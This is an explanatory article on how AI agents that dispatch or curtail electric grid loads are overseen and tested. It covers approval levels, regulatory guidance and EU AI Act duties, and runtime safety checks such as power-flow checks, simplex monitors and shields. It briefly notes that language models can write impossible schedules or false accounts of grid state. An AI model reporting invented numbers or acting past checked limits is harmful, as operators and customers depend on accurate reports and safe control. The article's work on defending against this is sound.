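# How AI agents that dispatch or curtail grid loads should be overseen and tested

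## How grid loads are dispatched and where learned software now acts

Power plants on an electric grid must produce, at every moment, almost exactly as much power as customers draw. Operators have mostly kept that balance by adjusting the plants' output, but they can also adjust how much customers draw. A load is anything that draws electricity, from an air conditioner to a data centre. Dispatch means telling a plant, battery or load how much to produce or consume, and when. Curtailment means deliberately holding a load or generator below what it would otherwise consume or produce.

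Software fitted to data now forecasts demand, advises control rooms and in some places switches loads itself. People who find it useful disagree about how to govern it. Some want a person to approve each action. Others would let the software act alone within limits checked beforehand, or would judge an automated load only by its performance. Which of these is feasible depends on the time available for a decision, which on the grid ranges from a fraction of a second to a day.

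### Balance, frequency and the layers of control

Power lines store almost no energy. When customers draw more than the plants are producing, the shortfall comes out of the motion of the spinning generators, and they slow down. Generators across a whole interconnected region turn in step, so the frequency of the alternating current (60 cycles per second, or hertz, in North America and 50 in Europe) sags everywhere at once. Any device can read the state of the balance from a wall socket. In the first moments after a disturbance, frequency changes at a rate of about

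$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus load, $S$ is the combined rating of the generators, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which their stored motion could supply that rating. Take a system of 100,000 megawatts (MW) with $H$ at 4 seconds, and suppose it loses a 1,000 MW plant. Frequency starts to fall by 0.075 hertz per second. With no response at all it would reach 59.5 hertz in about seven seconds, close to the point at which protective relays begin disconnecting customers.

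Seven seconds is too short for a telephone call, so the fastest layer of control is automatic. Governors on turbines and electronics on batteries measure frequency and increase their output as it falls, following settings that engineers chose long before. This response stops the fall but does not bring frequency back to normal.

Automatic generation control does that. Every few seconds a computer at the balancing authority, the organisation that must match supply and demand within one area, calculates the area's error:

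$$\text{ACE} = (\text{actual exports} - \text{scheduled exports}) + \beta\,(f - f_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of megawatts the area must contribute to the wider system for each hertz of frequency deviation. If an area exports 100 MW less than planned while frequency is 0.02 hertz low and $\beta$ is 2,000, its error is −140 MW. The computer then signals selected plants and batteries to make up the shortfall.

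Where an organised market exists, the market operator calculates, about every five minutes, the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets expected load without overloading any line. The results determine dispatch instructions and prices. The Texas system has about 1,250 generating units, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, which manages 90% of the state's load. A five-minute cycle repeats 288 times a day. Operators supervise it and can override it, but they do not approve each instruction. Day-ahead schedules, which determine which plants will run, leave hours for human review. Operators also plan months and years ahead, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*.

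Several other parties also influence dispatch. A reliability coordinator watches a wide region and can order balancing authorities and utilities to change output or cut load. The utility runs the local wires and carries out those orders. An aggregator is a company that controls many small loads or batteries and offers them to the grid as one resource. It picks which of its customers' devices to use. The customer decides whether to enrol and, in many programmes, whether to sit out a particular event.

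### How a load comes down

The least forceful way to change load is through price. A utility charges more in the early evening, and customers or their equipment may respond. The operator sends no instructions, so it has to estimate how much load will change. ERCOT lists making these estimates as a possible use of machine learning, including identifying the large customers who cut consumption during the few peak intervals that set their transmission charges.

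In a demand-response bid, a factory or an aggregator offers to cut consumption by, say, 10 MW at a stated price. If the market accepts the offer, the operator dispatches it much like a power plant. Payment depends on a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have consumed, since no meter can measure that.

With direct control, the utility or aggregator remotely switches a customer's device, such as a water heater, thermostat or car charger. The customer has agreed to this in advance and may not notice it. A controllable large load follows a power setpoint up and down at each dispatch interval, as a generator does. Some cryptocurrency mines in Texas work this way, and data centres have begun trials of flexible operation.

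When these run out, operators shed load. The reliability coordinator or balancing authority orders utilities to cut a stated number of megawatts, and the utilities open breakers on neighbourhood circuits, usually in rotation. Texas operators ordered cuts of about 20,000 MW at the worst of the February 2021 freeze. The last resort is automatic under-frequency shedding. Once frequency falls to a threshold (59.3 hertz for the first block in Texas), substation relays disconnect preset blocks of customers who did not volunteer, without any human action.

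Software that manages a fleet of water heaters curtails load, and so would software that chose which neighbourhoods lose power. A mistake by the water-heater software would only leave some households with lukewarm water. Much of the argument about oversight goes wrong because it treats these two kinds of software as one subject.

### Forecasters, learned controllers and language-model agents

A forecasting tool uses past load, weather, prices and live measurements to predict values for specific times, such as the number of megawatts at 17:05. ERCOT has built two, one for the charge held in batteries across the system and one for large flexible loads. Both update hourly and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven models of different types each make a prediction, and the tool averages them; a separate neural network adds a forecast for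 some extreme weather. A forecasting tool doesn't switch anything itself, but its errors can still affect the grid when a person or a dispatch program relies on its forecasts.

A learned controller takes in the state of the equipment and issues a command, using a rule derived from data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Training looks for a policy $\pi$, a mapping from each state $s$ to an action $a$, that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time. For a water heater, the state might be the tank temperature, hour and electricity price. The action would be to heat or to wait, and the reward would be the money saved minus a penalty for cold water. How well the controller works depends on whether the reward captures what people want and whether the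 simulator resembles the real grid.

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory review, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues report that researchers have studied reinforcement learning for automatic generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. They warn that a badly trained policy, or one fed manipulated inputs, could push the grid past its limits. Training in a realistic simulator helps, but good grid models are scarce. In one compromise they describe, a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation verifies it before release.

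A language-model agent takes in text, such as an operator's question, a procedure manual or the output of another program, and produces text and calls to other software. Nothing in its training enforces the laws of electricity. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a language model learns to predict the next word, so it can write an impossible dispatch schedule as fluently as a feasible one. They therefore strictly separate the solver's work from the model's. A trusted solver $\mathcal{T}$ computes a result $z = \mathcal{T}(h)$ from the state of the task $h$, and the model writes its answer $y = \mathcal{H}(x, c, z)$ from the request $x$, the context $c$ and that result. The model may explain $z$ but may not make it up, and a separate check tests $z$ against physical limits before an operator sees it.

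In their trials of electric-car charging, an agent built this way matched the solver's optimum, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. On the harder task of repairing simulated grids that had violated their operating limits after losing a component, the agent fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3%. A trusted solver can therefore keep an agent from reporting false numbers without making it good at finding the right action.

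### Five levels of authority

Programs of the same kind can have different authority to act on their output. Suppose power supply looks tight for the evening and a group of cold-storage warehouses could cut their load by 20 MW.

1. **Advise.** The software warns of the shortfall and may suggest a curtailment. The operator works out the instruction and sends it.
2. **Prepare an action.** The software drafts the complete instruction, naming the warehouses, the megawatts and the duration. The operator enters it into the control system or throws it away.
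3. **Act after approval.** The operator approves the draft and the software sends it.
4. **Act unless vetoed.** The software announces what it will do, waits two minutes, say, and sends the instruction unless the operator stops it.
5. **Act alone.** The software sends the instruction, and the operator can read about it afterwards.

The largest step is from the third level, where software needs an operator's approval to act, to the fourth, where it can act unless the operator vetoes the action. At the fourth level, an action can therefore go ahead because the operator is busy or asleep.

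Each function has its own level of autonomy, so one product can have several. It might act alone on reductions under 5 MW and need approval for larger ones. Stewart and colleagues recommend setting the level according to how serious the consequences could be. They say software that writes outage messages to customers can run unattended, while software that controls a transmission breaker should have a human supervisor.

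Under-frequency relays, governors and automatic generation control have acted on the grid without an operator's input for decades. Engineers wrote the rules these devices follow, so another engineer can read a relay's threshold and work out what it will do at 59.2 hertz. A learned controller at the same level has no such written rule to read, and policy needs to address that difference more than the automation itself.

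### What is running in 2026

The table places the better-known systems by the highest level that public descriptions support.

| System | Task | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO, Genie | Reviews requests to take grid equipment out of service | In production | Advise |
| ERCOT forecasters | Predict battery charge and large flexible loads | In operation | Advise |
| PJM, HyperQ | Checks applications to connect new plants | In operation | Advise |
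| MISO and Microsoft | Data platform for forecasting and planning | Announced January 2026 | No control role stated |
| EPRI, aLLarMa | Explains control-room alarms | Demonstration | Advise |
| EPRI, Raphson | Runs engineering studies | Research and development | Act after approval, in simulation only |
| Argonne, GridMind | Answers operators' questions using grid solvers | Research | Advise |
| Entergy Louisiana | Predicts equipment failure, reroutes power | In operation | Act alone, reportedly |
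| Kraken, AutoGrid Flex | Manage customers' devices and batteries | Commercial products | Probably act alone; little published detail |

The most developed control-room assistant is at the California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid. It handles outage requests, which the ISO describes as requests for planned maintenance, such as switching off a line or plant for repair. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in July 2025 staff were still testing four agents one at a time, including one that picked out keywords from free-form notes and another that searched for similar past outages. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which sells the system, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it has since gone live. Each night, before the reviewers start work, it goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes.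 Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of analyst time.

The evidence does not support comparing those two figures. People still do the reviews, and Khuhro does not say how many hours the software saved or how many problems the agents missed. A year earlier, according to Latitude Media, the ISO was still working out how long a review took without the software. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents" among the components, but they are autonomous only in that an event can start them without a person's request. Reviewers keep final authority, and none of the functions described sends instructions to a plant or a load.

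Other American grid operators are at a similar point or short of it. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, announced a partnership with Microsoft on January 6. The American Public Power Association quotes it as promising a unified data platform to predict grid conditions and speed up decisions. ESG Today's *Microsoft, MISO Partner to Modernize Grid for Increased Demand from Data Centers* lists forecasting and long-range transmission planning among the focus areas. At PJM, the operator for a block of eastern states, HyperQ checks, among other things, whether a developer has shown control of the proposed site. PJM's chief strategy officer said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). In Texas, ERCOT treats language models as a future possibility. One use it imagines is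 advising operators during an emergency on demand response or load shedding, which is the most drastic action an operator can order.

The research systems come closer to operational decisions, but they are not connected to live equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers aLLarMa as a public demonstration that answers plain-language questions about alarms. Its early version covers a single substation, and this year's update adds basic suggested actions. EPRI's Raphson writes a scope of work for an engineer to approve, and a group of agents then runs the simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* reports consistently correct results from tests on standard grid models with several commercial language models. As in the design that Rojas and colleagues favour, conventional tools compute every number and the operator receives a recommendation. The standard grid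 models have clean data, though, which a control room lacks during a storm.

There is little public evidence about software that acts alone. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as a success, where a system that reads smart-meter data has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by rerouting power automatically. They do not separate predicting which transformers will fail from sending crews and switching circuits, or specify how much of the switching the learned component chooses. Conventional automation has rerouted power around faults for years. The system also restores supply, which is a different task from dispatching load.

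Learned controllers that dispatch load today are most likely to do so through customers' devices. The same review lists Kraken, which grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, as software that learns customers' behaviour and controls their devices during peak demand. It also lists AutoGrid Flex among products that optimise the dispatch of small batteries and other local resources. These entries are based on the vendors' own pages. They do not distinguish decisions made by learned rules from those made by hand-written schedules, and they give no error rates. The performance figure that Stewart and colleagues report for Octopus is for a chatbot that handles 44% of customer inquiries. They rank real-time autonomous control of the grid itself as the use with the highest consequences, but they name only one commercial example of it, from Google and its Tapestry project, and give no operating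 results.

More of this software is coming. The US Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets a goal of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster, using deep learning and reinforcement learning. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities now use AI mostly for forecasting and ranking maintenance jobs, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace an AI system's action afterwards, from its input data to the reason for the result. A regulator who asked a utility that can't do this for the record of an automated curtailment might find that there was none.

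## The case for a human operator approving every action

Under the first of the three views, software may forecast, advise and draft instructions, but it may not dispatch or curtail any load until a person approves. Its supporters usually ask for "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers three different arrangements.

Requiring approval is the only form of oversight that puts a person's decision before every action. If the software proposes a 20 MW cut to warehouse load, it must wait for the operator to agree. Under a veto, it would make the cut unless the operator objected. A power to stop the system is weaker than either, because the software cuts load whenever its rule calls for it and the operator can only switch it off, perhaps after several cuts have already happened.

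### Why a person should decide

The case for human approval starts from the fact that some mistakes do far more harm than others. A curtailment that is slightly too large wastes a little money, but one on the wrong side of a congested line pushes more power through that line. If the line trips, its flow shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then trip too. Software that chose correctly in 99.9% of five-minute intervals would still be wrong about twice a week, and its average score would not show whether one of those errors could start a blackout.

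A simple inequality shows when approval is worth having. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, $q$ the chance that the operator catches it, $C$ the damage it would do, and $c$ the cost of the review, including any harm done by waiting. Approval pays when

$$p\,q\,C > c$$

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and the operator catches half of those. If a harmful action would do $50 million of damage, each review is worth $2,500, far more than a few minutes of an operator's time costs. If the worst outcome is $200 of lost comfort in one house, each review is worth one cent. The case for human approval is very strong for rotating blackouts and very weak for single water heaters. It also depends on $q$, the share of harmful proposals the operator catches, because an operator who approves everything adds delay and catches nothing.

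The second reason for requiring human approval is that it makes responsibility easier to trace. In North America, the person directing the high-voltage network in real time must hold a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the mandatory standards for that network. The operator can lose the certificate, and the employer can face penalties. When that person approves a curtailment, an investigator knows whom to ask and what was on the screen at the time. Tracing a decision through a chain of software agents is much harder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of a decision, so nobody can easily tell which component caused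 the error.

However, an operator's approval is meaningful only if the operator could have refused. An operator with eight seconds to review a list of 400 feeder circuits can't evaluate the agent's proposal, and holding that operator responsible gives the company someone to blame without making the grid safer. If approval is meant to provide accountability, operators need enough time and information to make a real decision.

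Third, a person can notice that a situation is new. A learned controller produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a hospital's freezers failed this morning and one of the warehouses is holding its vaccines. The operator may know this from a telephone call, but the controller has only measurements of temperature, price and load, which are all normal. Engineers can add a detector that flags unusual inputs, but it can flag only what somebody thought to measure. Language models have a related weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that developers typically train them to produce answers that people rate highly, rather than to recognise questions beyond their knowledge.

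No operator can approve a response that must come within seconds. Defenders of approval can answer that engineers approved the written rules of governors and relays in advance. Nobody can approve a learned controller that way, so to be consistent, defenders should keep such controllers out of the fastest layers of grid control and use them where operators have minutes or hours to decide.

An aggregator with 50,000 water heaters can't ask for 50,000 approvals, so "every action" has to mean every instruction, such as "cut 20 MW in this district from 17:00 to 19:00". The software then picks the heaters. The operator's control depends on what the instruction specifies. If it specifies only the total, the software might take all 20 MW from one overloaded neighbourhood circuit or from one where the cut does no good.

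### NERC's advice and the security agencies' stricter version

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC recommends that the operator have the final input on actions the software generates. The paper covers narrow AI, meaning software built for particular tasks rather than for general reasoning. Under this recommendation, software may draft an instruction and transmit it once the operator agrees. "Final input" most naturally means approval beforehand, though the designer of a veto system could argue that an operator with two minutes to object also has the final input.

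NERC can penalise a company for breaking a reliability standard but not for ignoring the white paper. Even so, grid operators describe their plans in terms similar to the paper's. ERCOT, for example, presents machine learning as decision support that gives its operators recommendations at critical moments so they can decide faster.

Security agencies have gone further. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner bodies in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies sort it with the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels:

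| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use the agencies give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
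| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of exported data |

The agencies observe that, in current practice, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This observation doesn't prohibit other arrangements. In a table of risks, however, they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such models can invent plausible but false information and pass it to the people making decisions.

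This is stricter than NERC's position because an operator can have the final input and still make the wrong decision, for example by approving a load cut after reading a false account of the grid. By this reasoning, a language model should not be used in safety decisions, even as an adviser, unless the operator can check its account against instruments. The agencies recommend training staff to make such checks using voltage readings, other sensors or their own senses.

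The sentence has a narrow scope because the agencies define safety as preventing physical harm to people or property. By that definition, choosing which neighbourhoods lose power in a freeze is a safety decision, but choosing which car chargers to pause for an hour to save money usually isn't. The agencies' advice on AI in general is also softer. They say operators should "limit" its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and use caution because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also want failsafe mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual control, and contracts that let the operator disable a vendor's AI features.

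One of their recommendations would enforce human control through network design. They prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system but gives it no persistent access in return. A language model on the business side could then recommend a curtailment, but a person would have to transfer the instruction to the control network. This suits a substation better than an aggregator, whose business and control systems may be a single system that runs on cloud servers and switches water heaters over the internet.

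In their 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to start by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to widen their access and independence in phases as evidence accumulates. If an agent fails, the organisation should reduce that independence. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should get human approval before any high-impact action, and should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

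For grid loads, this would let an agent start by drafting messages to customers or scheduling a few chargers, but block it from moving on to feeder circuits on its own. The paper was written mainly for office and business computing and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for governing AI in operational technology. Its default of stopping when uncertain also creates a problem on a grid that it doesn't create in an office. If supply is already short, an agent that stops and waits for a reply leaves the shortage in place.

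Both sets of guidance are voluntary. In the 2025 document the agencies say outright that it imposes no requirements.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act requires makers of these systems to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

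Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

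This does not require a grid operator to approve each action. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the same article generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have confirmed it, but it has no equivalent rule for electricity. A learned controller could curtail load by itself and comply, provided a trained person could override and stop it.

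Whether the article applies depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition probably covers a program that picks the circuits for a rotating blackout, whatever its vendor calls it, because a bad choice could cut power to someone's breathing machine. It probably doesn't cover a program that shifts water heating to hours when electricity is cheap.

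The official examples leave much between those two unsettled. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of classification examples, treats software that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown as high-risk, but not software that warns a control centre of a coming outage, after which the operator may switch loads, even though both advise a person. The Commission explains that the warning is only one of several precautions and isn't essential to safe operation. It adds that a false warning creates no outage, which is true only if the operator doesn't disconnect customers because of it.

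None of the electricity examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI is a system that curtails load itself. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says the draft was open for comment until 23 July. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the critical infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to qualify.

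The duties do not apply yet. The July amendments moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers said the delay was needed partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. Some existing systems also still have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act covers American vendors who sell in Europe because it applies to providers wherever they are established, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company selling one product on both continents may therefore build in the override and the stop button for all its customers.

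### American states

California's Senate Bill 833, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have required a person to monitor AI systems in critical infrastructure in real time and approve their proposed actions before execution. It applied to infrastructure under state agencies, so it would not have covered privately owned utilities. The bill did not become law that year.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, imposes a much lighter duty. Anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but the act doesn't require a person to approve the system's actions.

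| Document | Power it gives a person | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper, 2024 | Approval, on the natural reading of "final input" | Advice |
| CISA and partners, 2025 | A human in the loop for most active control; power to disable AI features | Voluntary |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Approval of high-impact actions; power to interrupt any task | Voluntary |
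| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power to override or reverse an output and to stop the system | Binding on high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 |
| California Senate Bill 833 | Approval of each action | Not enacted in 2025 |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | None of the three | In force |

Advice and a bill that failed to pass in 2025 thus call for prior approval, while the binding European rule requires only that an operator be able to override or stop the system. Stopping software that controls electrical loads can itself cause harm. If an operator halts it while the warehouses are off, they may stay off until the food spoils. If every load comes back at once, the surge may be worse than the original shortage. Engineers therefore have to define Article 14's "safe state" for each kind of load before the software runs, including how long the load may stay off and how quickly it may return.

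## The case for letting software act within checked limits

Some researchers and engineers would let software dispatch or curtail load without waiting for a person, provided that a separate, much simpler program first checks each action against fixed limits. If the check is sound, it stops bad actions before they reach the equipment, so it matters far less how good the learned controller is or whether an operator has time to review what it proposes.

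The idea of letting software act within checked limits predates proposals to use language models on the grid. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, and proposed using simple software to control complex software. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies this principle to grids by using a conventional calculation to determine whether to release a command that a language model proposes. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) accepts that division of labour but argues that the check needs evidence of its own. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's safety as staying within physical, legal and procedural limits, even when goals conflict or information is incomplete.

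The argument is that a proposed action is easier to check than to choose. Choosing which of 50,000 water heaters to switch off, and when, involves forecasts, prices and customers' habits, while checking whether one proposed cut would overload a line takes some arithmetic. An engineer can test that calculation at its limits and approve it in advance, as with relays and remedial action schemes, which trip load or generation when they detect set conditions. The approval still holds if the model changes, because the check works the same way whatever produced the proposal.

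Checks are also fast. On a small standard test grid, half of Rafy's checks finished within 0.18 milliseconds. Checks take longer on a real network, which has thousands of connection points, but a five-minute dispatch interval leaves plenty of time. They also don't slow down after hundreds of instructions.

### How a checked action reaches the equipment

Suppose again that an agent tries to cut the load of some cold-storage warehouses by 20 MW. The designer first removes the agent's direct access to the equipment, so that it can only fill in a command from a fixed list. Rafy's list has four entries: change a generator's output, open a line, shed a stated fraction of the load at one bus (a point where lines, generators and loads meet), or do nothing. Software rejects any command with an unknown target, a missing field or a number out of range. For the warehouses, the list could be as short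 as "curtail" and "restore", which would leave the agent no command for changing a relay setting.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that uses a similar list to keep the model's reasoning separate from the execution of commands. The design also requires an operator's approval, so a utility can adopt a check without giving up human approval.

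Next come the operating limits, the fixed bounds within which the software may act without asking. For a change in load of $\Delta P$ megawatts lasting $T$ hours, they might be

$$|\Delta P| \le P_{\max}, \qquad \left|\frac{dP}{dt}\right| \le R, \qquad T \le T_{\max}$$

with $P_{\max}$ at 20 MW, $R$ at 2 MW per minute and $T_{\max}$ at two hours. The cap on duration protects the food, and the cap on rate prevents all the compressors from restarting together. The cap on power has to cover running totals, since ten permitted cuts of 5 MW add up to a cut of 50 MW.

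Limits can also vary by the hour. PG&E, the utility that serves much of northern California, sends some flexible customers an hourly ceiling based on the forecast loading of the equipment that constrains them, such as a substation transformer. PG&E (2025) told its state regulator that it had managed load this way at a 6 MW battery and a 4.5 MW charging station, with schedules of up to 72 hours. Below the ceiling, the customer's own software can charge vehicles in any order.

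Such ceilings are hard to calculate for three-phase circuits with uneven loads, because a customer who draws less than the limit on one phase can worsen the voltage on another. Engineers usually check that the network can cope when every customer is at the limit, which can miss this problem. De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems*, therefore calculate limits that hold across the whole permitted range. They also examine the trade-off between preventing network violations and leaving customers room to act.

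A command within its caps can still overload a line elsewhere, so a power-flow check calculates how the command would change flows and voltages before the software releases it. Rafy's program applies the command to a snapshot of the grid and solves for the new flows. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the load shed stays within two budgets, one for all customers and one for critical ones. Rafy uses the simpler "DC" calculation, which covers real power but not voltage. Xia's check uses a full voltage calculation, which matters on neighbourhood circuits, where voltage often reaches its limit first.

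If measurements stop arriving, the check has no current data, so the equipment needs a default it can apply without instructions. The site has to store that default because the same failure may also block new commands. PG&E advises prospective customers to find out whether their local devices can store a default charging schedule for use when communications fail. In South Australia, a rooftop solar system that loses contact for too long may export no more than 1.5 kW, according to the state Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023). A low fixed limit is a good default if planners have confirmed that the network can handle every site falling back to it at once.

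When a command fails the check, TwinGridShield makes no change to the grid. It lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the case to an operator, who sees the hard cases instead of every routine instruction. It also logs every decision, and each log entry depends on the one before, so later tampering can be detected. A regulator could use the log to trace an automated curtailment.

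Few published systems go this far. In a comparison of language-model agents for grids, Rojas and colleagues list only their own system as having both an explicit check and a safe way to fail, and they describe the check in Argonne's GridMind as implicit. In another comparison, Rafy found no explicit check of physical consequences reported for GridMind or two other systems. Both comparisons come from people with a competing design, but Al-Refai and colleagues, who surveyed power systems and three other engineering fields, reached the similar conclusion that developers have done little to integrate formal verification and monitoring during operation.

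### A power-flow check on three buses

Imagine a grid in which three identical lines join three buses. Generators at buses 1 and 2 supply 210 and 90 MW, and bus 3 has a load of 300 MW. Power from bus 1 can reach the load directly or by way of bus 2. The roundabout route has twice the impedance, so it carries half as much: two-thirds of generator 1's power takes line 1–3 and one-third goes round. By the same reasoning, one-third of generator 2's power arrives over line 1–3. The flow on that line is

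$$F_{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}G_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}G_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}(210) + \tfrac{1}{3}(90) = 170 \text{ MW}$$

against a limit of 180 MW.

The agent now proposes to restore 60 MW of load that it curtailed earlier at bus 3, with generator 1 supplying the extra power. The flow would be $\tfrac{2}{3}(270) + \tfrac{1}{3}(90) = 210$ MW, which exceeds the 180 MW limit, so the check blocks the proposal. Restoring 30 MW from generator 2 instead gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(210) + \tfrac{1}{3}(120) = 180$ MW, exactly the limit, so the check allows it. A rule that treated every restoration as safe would have allowed the first proposal and overloaded the line by 30 MW.

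An agent that controls only load doesn't choose which generator responds. If generator 1 covers the 30 MW instead, the flow reaches 190 MW. It also reaches 190 MW if two aggregators each ask to restore 30 MW from generator 2 and the check approves both requests against the same snapshot. Whoever runs the check therefore has to reserve the capacity that each approval uses. Geth's 2026 talk on Australian practice, *Dynamic operating envelopes*, accounts for this by defining a limit for rooftop solar as the largest exports that customers can all make simultaneously without breaking the network's limits.

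Now suppose the line's true rating is 10% lower, at 162 MW, while the model still uses 180 MW. The starting flow of 170 MW is already unsafe, and the check would still release the 30 MW. Refusing every command would also leave the line overloaded. Reducing the flow to 162 MW would require a change such as a 12 MW cut in load, with a matching cut in generator 1's output.

### Simplex controllers and shields

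Because refusing a command leaves the grid as it was, older designs for supervising untrusted software often include a backup that can act. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one such design, in which a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee runs alongside a simple safe controller, and a monitor switches control between them. Engineers first used simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software without stopping it. More recently, they have used neural networks as the high-performance controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends simplex for systems with learned components because realistic ones still cannot be completely verified.

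The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. If action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $f(x,a)$, the monitor lets the learned controller act only when

$$f(x,a) \in \mathcal{R}$$

Suppose a warehouse must stay below −18 °C, warms by half a degree an hour with the power off, and needs up to an hour to restart its compressors. A monitor has to hand control to an ordinary thermostat by −18.5 °C, because the warehouse could warm by another half a degree before the compressors restart.

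Shielding applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that sits either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces a choice only if that choice would break a rule. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A program then computes the shield in advance by treating operation as a game against the environment and ruling out any state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield therefore acts early enough to prevent violations, just as a car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge. The computation needs only a coarse model of the environment, but the model must include everything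 the real system might do.

A shield that replaces an action can pick the permitted action nearest to the one the learner proposed:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is the proposal and $A_{\text{safe}}$ the set of permitted actions. On the three-bus grid, line 1–3 has 10 MW to spare. If neither generator reduces its output, and they add $x_1$ and $x_2$ megawatts, the permitted restorations satisfy

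$$\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 \le 10$$

The agent asked for 60 MW from generator 1. If distance is measured by the change in each generator's output, the nearest permitted action is 15 MW from generator 1. If it is measured by megawatts of load restored, the nearest is 30 MW from generator 2, which restores twice as much power to customers. An engineer has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice is part of the dispatch decision.

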